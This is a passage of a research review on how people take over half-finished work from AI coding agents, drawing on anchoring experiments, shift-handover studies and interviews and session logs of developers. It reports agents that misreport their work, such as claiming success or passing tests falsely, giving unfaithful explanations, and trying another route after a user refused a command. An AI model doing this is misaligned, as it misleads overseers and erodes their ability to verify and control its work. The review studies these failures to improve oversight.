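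It is still surprising that the combined reviews didn't contain more faults than developers found alone. If developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews had searched as well as those who worked alone, and had found faults independently of ChatGPT, the combined reviews would have contained about 71% of the faults (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). ChatGPT and people probably both notice the easier faults, so the realistic figure is lower, but one would still expect more than 50%. Developers who worked alone also commented on a total of 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the reviews drew the developers' attention to the places they mentioned.

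Another explanation is that the developers may have had less time to search for issues themselves. Reviews took about as long with ChatGPT's help as without it, and the developers first had to read and verify an average of 8.8 issues. The study can't separate the two explanations, but both imply that a successor who starts from the agent's account will find less beyond it than they might expect. Deferring to the supplied review helped when it was right. Developers who received the complete list kept practically all of it, and their final reviews usually contained every planted fault.

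Emergency physicians face a similar situation when they read a triage note, a nurse's short description of an arriving patient's problem. Dan Ly and colleagues (2023) studied patients with a history of heart failure who came to US veterans' hospitals short of breath. Physicians were less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung when the note named heart failure. But those patients may have had more obvious signs of heart failure, in which case testing them less often was partly sensible deference to the note.

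*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats anchoring as an effect on how people weigh information, separate from changes in which evidence they look for. By that definition, Ly's physicians and Tufano's reviewers may not have been anchored, because what changed was their search. This is arguably the worse problem for a successor, who can't weigh the evidence in a file they never open.

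### Letting go of a first view

People can also anchor to their own opinions. At a large AI conference in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews after authors replied to their criticisms. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial that tested whether anchoring could explain why reviewers seldom change their scores.

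The experimenters wrote a fake research paper and asked 108 researchers to review it. The control group saw an animated graph in which the proposed method improved on the baseline by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other group saw the animation frozen at an early frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02 points. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed the frozen graph on a technical error, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

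The frozen graph had lowered the first scores for the paper's evaluation. A randomly chosen control score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the frozen-graph group 64% of the time, counting ties as half. After the revisions, this happened 49% of the time, so the two groups were nearly equal. Liu and colleagues had expected anchoring but found no significant evidence of it.

The trial had only 108 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. The reviewers also had an unusually easy reason to change their minds, because they had been told that the first version was faulty. A successor rarely gets such a notice about an agent's report. Still, the reviewers gave up their first opinion when they met good evidence against it, which gives some reassurance to anyone who wants successors to form their own opinion before reading the agent's.

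### Adopting a value and adopting a problem

A successor can adopt a particular claim from an agent's account, such as the batch count, or the account's framing, such as the idea that the job is to copy every row. The experiments mostly cover claims and impressions.

| Study | What people received | What they could adopt from it | Evidence for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | A random number | A value | None |
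| Beck and colleagues | A suggested figure | A value | The original table |
| Liu and colleagues | A paper with a faulty graph | Their own first score | The corrected graph |
| Alessa and colleagues | A summary with a changed tone | An overall impression | None |
| Xu, Dash and colleagues | A summary that took a side | An attitude | Other search results |
| Tufano and colleagues | A list of faults | A view of where the problems are | The code |
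| Ly and colleagues | A named condition | A diagnosis | Examination and tests |

The studies by Tufano and by Ly come closest to examining how a problem is defined, because a list of faults or a named condition affects what seems worth investigating. But the purpose of the job stayed fixed in both. Everyone agreed that the reviewer should find faults and the physician should find out why the patient was short of breath.

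Some psychologists use "framing" more narrowly, to mean wording a choice as a gain or a loss. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), Gurney, Miller and Pynadath had 400 people search for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one of them. Half saw the highest possible score above the dials, as an anchor, and scores appeared as either points gained or points lost. Both changes affected how people worked with the helper, and some participants, mainly those who saw losses, trusted it too much and got worse results. But the aim was always to find the highest score, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a helper pursues the wrong aim.

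Medical evidence on anchoring includes case reports and interviews. *Vascular Anchoring Bias in a Type A Aortic Dissection Survivor* describes a patient who had survived a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. When the patient later developed a liver mass and then pain in the side, doctors first considered problems with the blood vessels. The causes were a benign growth and a stone in the urinary tract. This is only one patient, and checking first for another tear was reasonable because a missed one can kill. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care outside hospitals, found three studies that reported anchoring, using interviews, other qualitative methods or patient records. None of these methods experimentally varies a clinician's first diagnosis.

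Data/frame theory predicts that a ready-made definition of the problem will be hard to give up, but these experiments do not test that prediction.

### Remedies and what they cost

Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but the peer-review trial suggests that people can revise an opinion they formed early. Forming an opinion first doesn't guarantee independence, though. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people moved toward the opinions of a politically biased model even when it favoured the party they opposed.

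The drawback is that the successor must read the work an extra time before getting any help, which people may resist. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that supplied an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

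**Cognitive forcing** adds a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, such as a delay or a requirement to answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In Rastogi's study, workers with 25 seconds for each prediction disagreed with the AI's reversed predictions more often than workers with 10 seconds. Collins notes that this result was barely significant and that, across the conditions of the second experiment, anything that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

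A form that asks successors to justify only their disagreements with the agent would probably make them agree more, as Beck's extra field for the correct figure did. Asking for evidence whether they agree or disagree would remove that incentive, but it would take a few minutes even when the agent is right.

A takeover screen could show the log, diff and test results but hide the agent's conclusion. Moving the conclusion further down the page is probably not enough, since the position of the search summaries mattered little. Hiding everything the agent recorded would add a lot of work, judging by the extra steps that KC and Budathoki's AI successors needed without the raw trace. Hiding only the diagnosis might avoid most of that work, but no experiment described here has tested this.

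A competing account of the same problem could come from a second model, or from the agent itself if it had to name the most likely alternative to its own explanation. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, in which a list of assumptions helped some readers. A second account could also do the harm that Collins describes, since a plausible wrong alternative could draw people away from a correct diagnosis. It would add little if both accounts came from the same log, because neither would mention a file that the agent never opened. The wider spread of lines in Tufano's unaided reviews suggests that a person who reads the project independently would contribute more.

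### An experiment on takeover itself

A direct test would give developers a half-finished repair and an agent's report that gives the wrong cause. Suppose a customer complains that some invoices have the wrong total. The agent reports a rounding error and has changed the rounding code so that one failing test now passes. The real fault is in a file the agent never opened, which assigns late-evening invoices to the next day and so applies the wrong exchange rate. One clue in the data is that every wrong invoice dates from after 7 p.m.

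The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups, each with 30 minutes per task. They would remove the agent's comments from the log, leaving only its actions and their results, because otherwise people who read the log first would find the diagnosis there.

| Group | First 10 minutes | Next 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Report first | The report, then the files and log | Everything |
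| Files first | Files and log | Everything, including the report |
| Files first, written view | Files and log, ending with a written diagnosis | Everything, including the report |
| No report | Files and log | Files and log |

The design includes a group that writes a diagnosis because reading order and commitment to an opinion are separate remedies, and either might work alone. Each participant would do four tasks, only one with a misdiagnosis, and would know in advance that about a quarter of the reports were wrong. Giving people an accurate figure for the agent's reliability answers Collins's objection. The three correct reports would also show whether a remedy makes people reject good diagnoses.

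At the end of each task, everyone would name the cause and cite two pieces of evidence for it, so that agreeing with the agent took as much work as disagreeing. The main result would be:

Order effect = share naming the agent's wrong cause (report first) − share naming it (files first)

The researchers would also record which successors opened the file containing the real fault, to measure whether the report had narrowed their search. A question about the final diagnosis can miss this effect. To assess how much the successors understood, the researchers would record whether they repaired the fault and how confident they were, and ask them unannounced questions about the state of the project.

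Two existing designs include useful precautions. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered a trial in which managers look for planted errors in five documents, with each document appearing equally often in each position so that practice and fatigue don't favour any one of them. It also presents the same drafts as the work of an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee". *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of code review, labelled the same code as AI-written for some participants but not for others, and invented a name for the AI tool so that nobody had past experience of it. A takeover experiment could likewise attribute some reports to a human colleague, to see whether people treat an agent's account differently.

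If 50% of the report-first group and 30% of the files-first group named the wrong cause, the experiment would need about 96 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would need about 400 per group. These are large numbers for two-hour sessions with professional developers. The experiment also would not measure how often real agents misdiagnose a problem, because the researchers would have planted every mistake.

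A clear order effect would justify holding back the report until the successor has looked at the files. If reading order made no difference, but both groups named the wrong cause more often than people without a report, deference to the agent would be the likelier explanation, and telling successors more clearly how reliable the agent is would be a better remedy. If the group without a report blamed rounding just as often, people would be making the agent's mistake on their own, and hiding its report would not prevent it.

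## Evidence from other handovers: control rooms, driving, hospitals and mission control

Nurses, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics take over work they haven't watched at every change of shift. Human-factors researchers have measured how well the newcomer gets up to date, in a few cases with thousands of patients. None of these newcomers read an agent's transcript, so only part of each result applies to taking over from an AI agent.

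### Supervisors who see the data and miss the meaning

Much of the research on the out-of-the-loop problem goes back to an experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995). Participants made navigation decisions by hand, left them to an expert system (a program that recommends a choice), or worked at levels of automation in between. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide without it.

People who had relied on the automation were slower to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They knew the basic facts (Level 1) about as well as people who had worked by hand, but understood less well what those facts meant for the goal (Level 2, comprehension). Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following it.

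The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg may be an example of the same failure. A presentation from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, suggests that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The two settings begin with the same digits, so a pilot could read the number correctly and still misunderstand what the aircraft was about to do.

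A successor who reads an agent's log should expect a similar gap. In the billing case, the successor can find the number of copied batches with one search, but can't find the meaning of a blank currency field by searching. The experiment doesn't show how large the gap will be for someone reading a log, because its participants were in a different position. They had been present throughout, which should have helped them, but they had also been passive, unlike someone who searches a log with a question in mind.

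One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines levels of automation between manual and fully automatic control, which researchers had suggested would keep operators involved. This might help the engineer who started the billing job, but it does nothing for the colleague who first hears of the job on Friday afternoon.

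### What drivers recover in seconds

Two extra seconds can make a large difference when a driver takes over from an automated car. In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a simulator study from SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, then had either four or six seconds before they had to drive. Latent hazards are places where a danger could emerge, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. People with four seconds looked at 29% of the latent hazards on average, and people with six seconds looked at 47%.

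Even the second group missed more than half. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* used a stricter standard, comparing drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard with drivers who had been in control all along. The drivers who resumed control needed about eight seconds to match the others' awareness. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, cite earlier research that puts the figure for visually distracted drivers at about seven seconds.

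These figures mostly concern noticing things. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) also tested a harder judgement, the speed of other cars. Participants watched animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on a view from above. The number and position of the cars they placed became more accurate as the clips got longer, but only up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers need those speeds to predict where the gaps will be (Level 3), so they take longer to become able to predict the traffic than to describe it.

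Recovery times from driving are too short to apply to text, because a driver takes in most of a road scene in a few glances, while a reader at 240 words a minute gets through 48 words in 12 seconds. The order of recovery is more likely to carry over. In the billing log, a single line gives the number of batches copied, but seeing the danger on Sunday takes several entries and a calculation.

A successor also usually has more time than a driver. At 4 p.m. on Friday, the billing successor has 34 hours before the switch. An engineer called at 1:55 a.m. on Sunday would be in a position much more like the driver's, with five minutes to read about 1,200 words of a log many times that length.

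### Returning to a screen that has changed

People who return to their own work after an interruption recover quickly. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, sampled over 13,000 interruptions and found that responses sped up smoothly over about the first 15 seconds. They explain this as people gradually retrieving the task from memory. A successor has no memory of the agent's work and so can't recover this way.

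A closer match is the operator who looks away from a situation that keeps changing. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, asked 35 people to watch a simulated naval air map with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an aircraft turning toward their ship or suddenly losing altitude. Each 15-minute scenario had an average of 36 such changes and five interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, during which the screen went blank and the aircraft kept moving. Each participant used one of five displays.

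| Display | What it showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The current map | 23 seconds to report a change after an interruption, with many misses |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed, on request | 32 seconds, with only half of the changes reported |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with a red triangle on each aircraft that changed | Fewer misses than with no aid or plain replay |
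| Markers | Red triangles on the map until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong reports |
| Change table | One row per change: the time, the aircraft and a short description | 10 seconds, no misses and the fewest wrong reports |

Over the whole task, people with the table responded 57% faster than people with no aid. In one analysis, people with plain replay did worse than those with no aid, because watching it took time and they still missed many changes. People nevertheless used replay about 30 times in each scenario. St. John and colleagues think its realistic feel misled them.

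Markers by themselves showed participants that an aircraft had changed but not how, and many guessed. The red nodes in Yan and colleagues' display of an agent's run have much the same limitation.

A transcript can still be useful to a successor who has a table of changes, because it contains some of the reasons for the work, while a replayed map contains none. The replay also ran at a fixed speed, whereas a reader can search a transcript, skip parts and go back. The result is mainly evidence against reading the transcript from top to bottom just because the work happened in that order.

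The table's success also depended on the experimenters having decided in advance which changes were significant, and on the software detecting all of them. Nobody has such a list for an agent's work. A table of every change in the billing case would include the new scheduler entry, if the software looked outside the project's files, and a row showing that 1,140 currency fields went from blank to US dollars. Both rows would be useful, but they would sit among several hundred others, and the second would not show that the conversion was wrong. Smallman had also developed the table himself, and the study spread 35 people over five displays, so each result rests on about seven people.

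Later studies of similar aids had more mixed results. Farzan Sasangohar, Stacey Scott and Mary Cummings built a tool to help people who supervise teams of drones recover from interruptions. In their user study, the tool made recovery slower but decisions more accurate, especially in complex situations, and it tended to help participants without military experience more than those with it. Slower but more accurate recovery suits a takeover with hours to spare. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues compared a change table with a timeline display in a simulated maritime task where people had several duties at once. Testing with several duties matters because an aid that helps with one can draw attention away from another.

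### Notes left on the workbench

Shift workers have to catch up with another person's half-finished work, rather than with a machine or a moving situation as in the studies so far, and mistakes can be fatal. Continental Express Flight 2574 crashed in Texas in 1991, killing all 14 people on board. During maintenance the night before, workers had removed a row of fasteners from the leading edge of the tail's left stabilizer and never put them back. Investigators found that the two shifts might have caught the error if they had followed the handover procedures.

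Parke, Hobbs and Kanki simulated this kind of work in an experiment at NASA, reported in *Passing the Baton*. Fifty people replaced "corroded" nuts and washers on bolts in ten-minute shifts, which were too short to finish a repair, and then had five minutes to hand the job to the next person. Everyone worked under all five handover conditions. A bolt counted as wrong if someone had worked on it and left parts missing, in the wrong order or of the wrong type.

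| What the next person received | Bolts wrong, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Written notes | 6.2 |
| No message, only the parts as the last person had laid them out | 4.8 |
| Written notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Written notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Written notes and a face-to-face briefing | 3.5 |

People who could leave only notes wrote much more than the others, but their successors made the most errors, so the longer notes did not make up for the missing conversation. The experiment doesn't show that notes do harm, because the difference in errors between notes and no message at all was not statistically significant.

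The reason is less clear. Being able to ask questions may not explain the advantage. Newcomers in the face-to-face condition asked an average of 3.7 questions per handover, but people who got a recording could ask none and did almost as well. Parke and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from non-verbal cues, such as tone of voice or pointing at the right bolt. An agent's report has none of these cues, so a statement the agent has good grounds for looks the same as a guess.

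The parts on the bench correspond to the project files available to an agent's successor, and people learned a striking amount from them. The written notes are less comparable to an agent's notes, because members of the public wrote them by hand in five minutes, about an unfamiliar task, and the next person had only ten minutes to read them and work. An agent can write a clear page in seconds, and its successor usually has time to read it.

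Parke and colleagues also cite a finding from air traffic control that a quarter of all operational errors happen in the first 15 minutes after one controller relieves another. This figure has no baseline. If controllers typically stayed in position for an hour, a quarter of their errors would fall in the first 15 minutes even if handovers had no effect. Controllers also sometimes hand over part of their work because they are overloaded, and errors are more likely at those times regardless of who is working.

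### How flight controllers get up to date

The most detailed description of a good handover comes from the space shuttle. *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson and Woods, 2001) reports on 16 shift changes observed at NASA's Johnson Space Center during a single mission. The shifts overlapped by an hour, but the controllers used little of it for briefing. According to Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), incoming controllers first read the log of past events, then questioned the outgoing controller for about five minutes, sometimes starting with a question as broad as "What's going on?" A later paper by the same group gives ten minutes as typical.

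*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) compared mission control with nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. All four settings relied on a spoken, face-to-face update, and in all of them incoming staff also looked at the current state of the system themselves and read recent log entries.

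Outgoing dispatchers and shuttle controllers had several habits that have no counterpart in an agent's records. In ambulance dispatch, a map already showed where the vehicles were, so the outgoing dispatcher talked mainly about where the map was wrong or incomplete, such as a bad satellite position or a broken stretcher. An agent's final report describes what the agent did, which the log already shows, but seldom describes where the log would mislead a reader. Outgoing shuttle controllers also passed on their position on decisions that might come up again. One told his successor he thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during re-entry, so the successor could defend that view if someone reopened the question. A billing agent working this way would have written that nobody should replace the batches with a single copy, and explained why.

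People also chose when to hand over. They finished short activities first, and a controller in mission control once put off the transfer for several hours when nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit. The billing agent stopped halfway through copying the invoices because its spending cap applied regardless of what it was doing. Mission control also briefed its off-duty "on call" controllers for 15 minutes every day so that they could step in quickly. A team could do the same with little effort by having one colleague read a long-running agent's progress messages each morning.

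Patterson and colleagues recommended automated logs as a supplement to the handover conversation but advised against replacing it. This was because NASA's existing logs recorded changes in sensor readings but did not pick out significant changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. Language models can now write a summary that covers all four, which the software of 2004 could not, but the evidence on agents' final reports gives little reason to think the models reliably pick the right items.

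The study describes what skilled people do but did not test whether these practices work. The observers had collected most of their notes for other purposes. Patterson and Woods concluded that prior knowledge matters a lot in these updates, which may be why five or ten minutes were enough.

### Hospitals

Hospitals have tested handover methods by measuring real outcomes. I-PASS is a programme for resident doctors, named for the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the essentials. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced it in nine hospitals' paediatric residency programmes, with supporting training and observation, and compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change.

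Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable injuries hardly changed. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no randomised control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could account for some of the gain. The steady rate of unpreventable injuries makes a general trend less likely.

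I-PASS combined a fixed format with training, observation by senior doctors and changes to how doctors spoke to each other, so the study can't show which part mattered. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, a structured note alone was no better than a free-form summary for AI successors. The synthesis would be the easiest part of I-PASS to transfer. Patterson's group saw no one read information back during an update in any of their four settings, but a successor could do it in writing by stating the situation in a few sentences, then checking each one against the files and the running system. Checking with the agent is weaker, since the agent may simply agree.

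Simple comparisons of handovers can be misleading, as research on anaesthetists shows. Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Among patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely to another during the operation, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. Operations with a handover differ from others in many ways, partly because long and difficult ones are more likely to outlast a shift. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points.

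HandiCAP, a trial by Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022), avoided this problem by assigning handovers at random. It covered 1,817 patients in 12 German centres, all with serious existing illness and facing long operations. The combined outcome occurred in 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without. The estimated difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handover, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 points in favour to 1.9 points against. This interval excludes a harm as large as the one the Ontario researchers found. Most of the apparent harm in the observational data was therefore probably due to differences between operations that involved a handover and those that didn't.

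The trial shows that a handover need not harm patients when the incoming anaesthetist finds the patient on working monitors and a trained colleague who can explain the case. It is much weaker evidence about taking over from an agent that stopped hours ago. The Ontario result is a warning about method that also applies to agents. If a company finds that tasks people took over from agents turn out worse than tasks agents finished, the most likely explanation is that agents get stuck on the harder tasks.

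### Information lost and errors caught

Patterson and colleagues list the problems a failed update can cause for the newcomer, including a wrong model of the system, ignorance of important events, failure to anticipate what comes next, and repeated or abandoned work. The bolts and Flight 2574 are evidence that failed updates can cause such problems.

Handing a task to a new person may also help. Emily Patterson, quoted by Ohio State University, says that an outgoing worker may have "fixated on only one possible solution" and that a new person is one way to break the fixation. In the 16 shuttle handovers, newcomers asked 75 questions, eight of which were meant to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The count doesn't show how many errors these questions found.

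David Woods (1984) analysed 23 experienced nuclear power crews in 99 simulated emergencies, a study James Reason retells in his book *Human Error*. The crews noticed about half of their own mistakes in carrying out an action, but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which only someone from outside noticed.

The two cases are more compatible than they seem. Handovers mostly lose particular facts, like the missing fasteners, and newcomers mostly catch a wrong idea of the situation that the people who formed it can't see. If so, a successor to an agent starts with an advantage, because the log keeps the particular facts even when nobody mentions them. But the outsiders in the nuclear simulations had not first adopted the crew's diagnosis. A successor who reads the agent's report first loses some of that independence, so remedies that make people form their own view first matter more here than in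 an ordinary shift change.

Being new to a problem is not enough, though, because a second engineer who knew nothing about the billing business would probably still miss the currency mistake.

### When the predecessor is an agent

After most of the handovers that Patterson's group watched, the outgoing person could not be reached. A successor can often reopen an agent's session and ask it questions, but the answers may be less reliable than a person's. A flight controller asked why she did something can draw on an imperfect memory of doing it. A language model generates its answer when asked, from whatever text of the session it still has, which may be a summary if the session was long.

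An agent can give a fluent but wrong explanation of why it did something. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now old, and people also make up reasons for what they did, but "Do you know that for sure?" is still a weaker question to ask an agent than a colleague. The person taking over the billing task would do better to ask which file showed that a blank field meant US dollars, and then search the log for that file. The agent never opened one that did, so it would have to either name a file that doesn't support its answer or admit that it had assumed the currency.

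An agent's log also differs from a controller's. A controller's log is short because a person chose what to write in it, and in mission control the outgoing controller added a one-paragraph summary of the shift. An agent's log records every tool call, which makes it far more complete but also far longer. Shuttle controllers read the log through before a conversation, but doing the same with an agent's log could take an hour or more. Patterson's group found that newcomers turned to the automated logs only when there was a known problem or the system was unstable. A successor who follows that example will look up the failures and skip everything that ran without an error, including the command that scheduled the switch.

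Finally, people who hand over to each other have usually had the same training. An anaesthetist who hears that a patient is stable knows roughly what the colleague checked before saying so. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint work depends on participants being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions. Someone taking over from an agent can't safely make such predictions about it. It would be odd for a colleague to report that all tests pass without having run them, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that had done so. Experience with a particular agent might supply some of the missing knowledge, at least until its model is updated.

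## Observations and case reports from people who work with agents

Developers who use the same agent every day learn some of its habits and return to its finished work many times a week. Interviews and session logs show how they do this on tasks not set by an experimenter. There are also public accounts of a few incidents in which people had to find out what an agent had done.

### Four shortcuts

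Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Most never followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. They helped draft its plan and then reviewed the result, using four shortcuts they had developed. These shortcuts map fairly easily onto Endsley's levels, though the paper doesn't use them.

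| Shortcut | What the developer learns | What the developer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan as a record of the work | What the agent intended | Level 1: what the agent did |
| Taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct | That the code passed those tests | Level 2: whether the tests cover what the job requires |
| Skimming the changes, reasoning and summaries | Whether anything looks odd | Level 1: changes that look ordinary |
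| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | What the agent produced | Level 2: whether it is right, and so Level 3: how it might fail |

One participant looks only at the plan and the end result. Developers who drafted the plan with the agent at least understand it. But agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, so a successor who treats the plan as a record of what happened may believe the agent did work it never did.

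Another participant thought developers could stop reading the code if people reviewed the tests and the tests covered everything the product's managers and designers wanted. Tests that complete are hard to write. In the billing case, they would have to include an invoice with a blank currency field, and only someone who already knew the old rule would think to add one.

People who skim often compare the agent's work with the agent's own explanation. One developer reads the agent's reasoning, then the changes that follow, and concludes that the agent did the right thing if the two match. This can catch an agent that strays from its reasoning, but not one that reasons from a wrong assumption and then acts on it, as the billing agent did when it filled the blanks with US dollars.

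One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they had little basis for judging it. Another participant gives the same prompt to two agents and trusts the answer more when they agree. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can make the same mistake, and a newcomer to the subject would have trouble noticing it.

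### Good-enough review and small tasks

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce more than a person can inspect, so developers settle for a review that is good enough in the time they have. The researchers first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, and resolved this by going back to the participants' reasons for using the shortcuts.

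Those reasons explain why a developer skims, but they don't show that skimming is good enough. Testing that would require searching the same code for errors the developer missed, which an interview study can't do. When Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors, the participants' checks missed most of them.

The participants had also made their reviews easier in advance by splitting large jobs into pieces they could test separately and telling the agent which approach to take. A participant who skimmed the result therefore already knew the aim, the approach and roughly which files should have changed. Agents also finished these pieces quickly, which Dhanorkar and colleagues name as a limitation of their study because it made live monitoring optional and later review simpler. The person taking over the billing task, however, faces three days of work and had no part in planning it. Reviewers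 need shortcuts more on longer tasks because nobody can read everything, but the shortcuts are also less adequate there.

Not everyone accepted good-enough review. One participant reads and approves every line in shared systems, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on knowing how the code works. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes that nobody would rely on. Developers seem to set their standard of review by how much they will have to answer for, which is a lot for someone taking over a live billing service.

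In the interviews, one developer took over code that an agent had written at their request. They wanted to change something as minor as a font size, and spent a good while working out how the code functioned. Another developer avoids this problem by stopping an agent when it goes off course, discarding its work and starting again with a rewritten prompt. That is sensible for a small piece of code, but a fresh start would not undo the billing agent's changes to the live database or its entry in the scheduler.

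The study had 17 participants, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. It can establish that these habits exist and how developers justify them, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

### Doubt without checking

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the moments when an agent asks for permission to act, then surveyed 115 more. Of the survey respondents, 74% said they review an agent's work by looking through its changes themselves, 67% by checking its reasoning or logs, and 39% by using another tool or agent. Almost 63% said they sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim.

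People who had doubts did not always check. About 42% said they sometimes stop reading the reasoning early or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, three hours from a deadline, described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. The records can also be missing or hard to verify when people do want to look. One interviewee had seen an agent's reasoning disappear from the screen once the final answer appeared, and another found the history of operations hard to verify. Some 58% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions easier to find, since showing people more of everything would add to the load that already makes them give up.

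If a successor finds in a log that a colleague approved a risky command, the approval is weak evidence that anybody judged the command to be safe. Only 48% of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and Codex then stopped asking and tried another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone taking over the task would have to compare the refused commands with what the agent ran next.

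All these figures are self-reports from volunteers, and people may overstate how carefully they check. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood agents' behaviour, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial understanding or none. The two groups answered different kinds of question, so the gap doesn't measure how much people overstate, but it does suggest that fewer people check an agent's work than say they do. People probably underreport carelessness, and Salerno and colleagues think that the third who said they had become less careful is likely an underestimate.

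### Inaccurate progress reports in real sessions

Session logs don't depend on developers' memories because they preserve what developers typed at the time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. About 60% of the sessions were in code editors and the rest in command-line tools, where people tend to delegate larger jobs. The sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, a collection also used by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich and by Sun and colleagues, so the three studies are not independent.

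A language model, GPT-5.4, picked out 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded almost half because the text didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people then checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The agent misreported the state of its work in 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,600. This was the third most common complaint, after breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted. Typically the agent claimed success too early. It said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed, or it reported a successful upload or deployment that the next message contradicted. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent wrongly reported that a condition set by the developer was met. In nearly half, it was unclear from the conversation why the report was wrong, so a successor who discovers a false claim may still have to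 look elsewhere for its cause.

The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so the share of reports that are false could be much higher or much lower. It doesn't count developers who fixed a problem without complaining or those who believed a false report. The false reports that developers believed are the most likely to reach a successor, and after a handover the software's behaviour may be the only evidence that they are false.

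Tang and colleagues also say that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The rise is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within editor or command-line sessions alone. Much of it could come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common late in the period and have a higher share of inaccurate self-reports (26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editor sessions). Episodes per developer message also fell over the same months, so developers didn't necessarily encounter false reports more often.

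Most episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5%, the harm was extra effort and lost trust for the developer, and the agent caused damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 cases. But the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, so the division between these groups is approximate.

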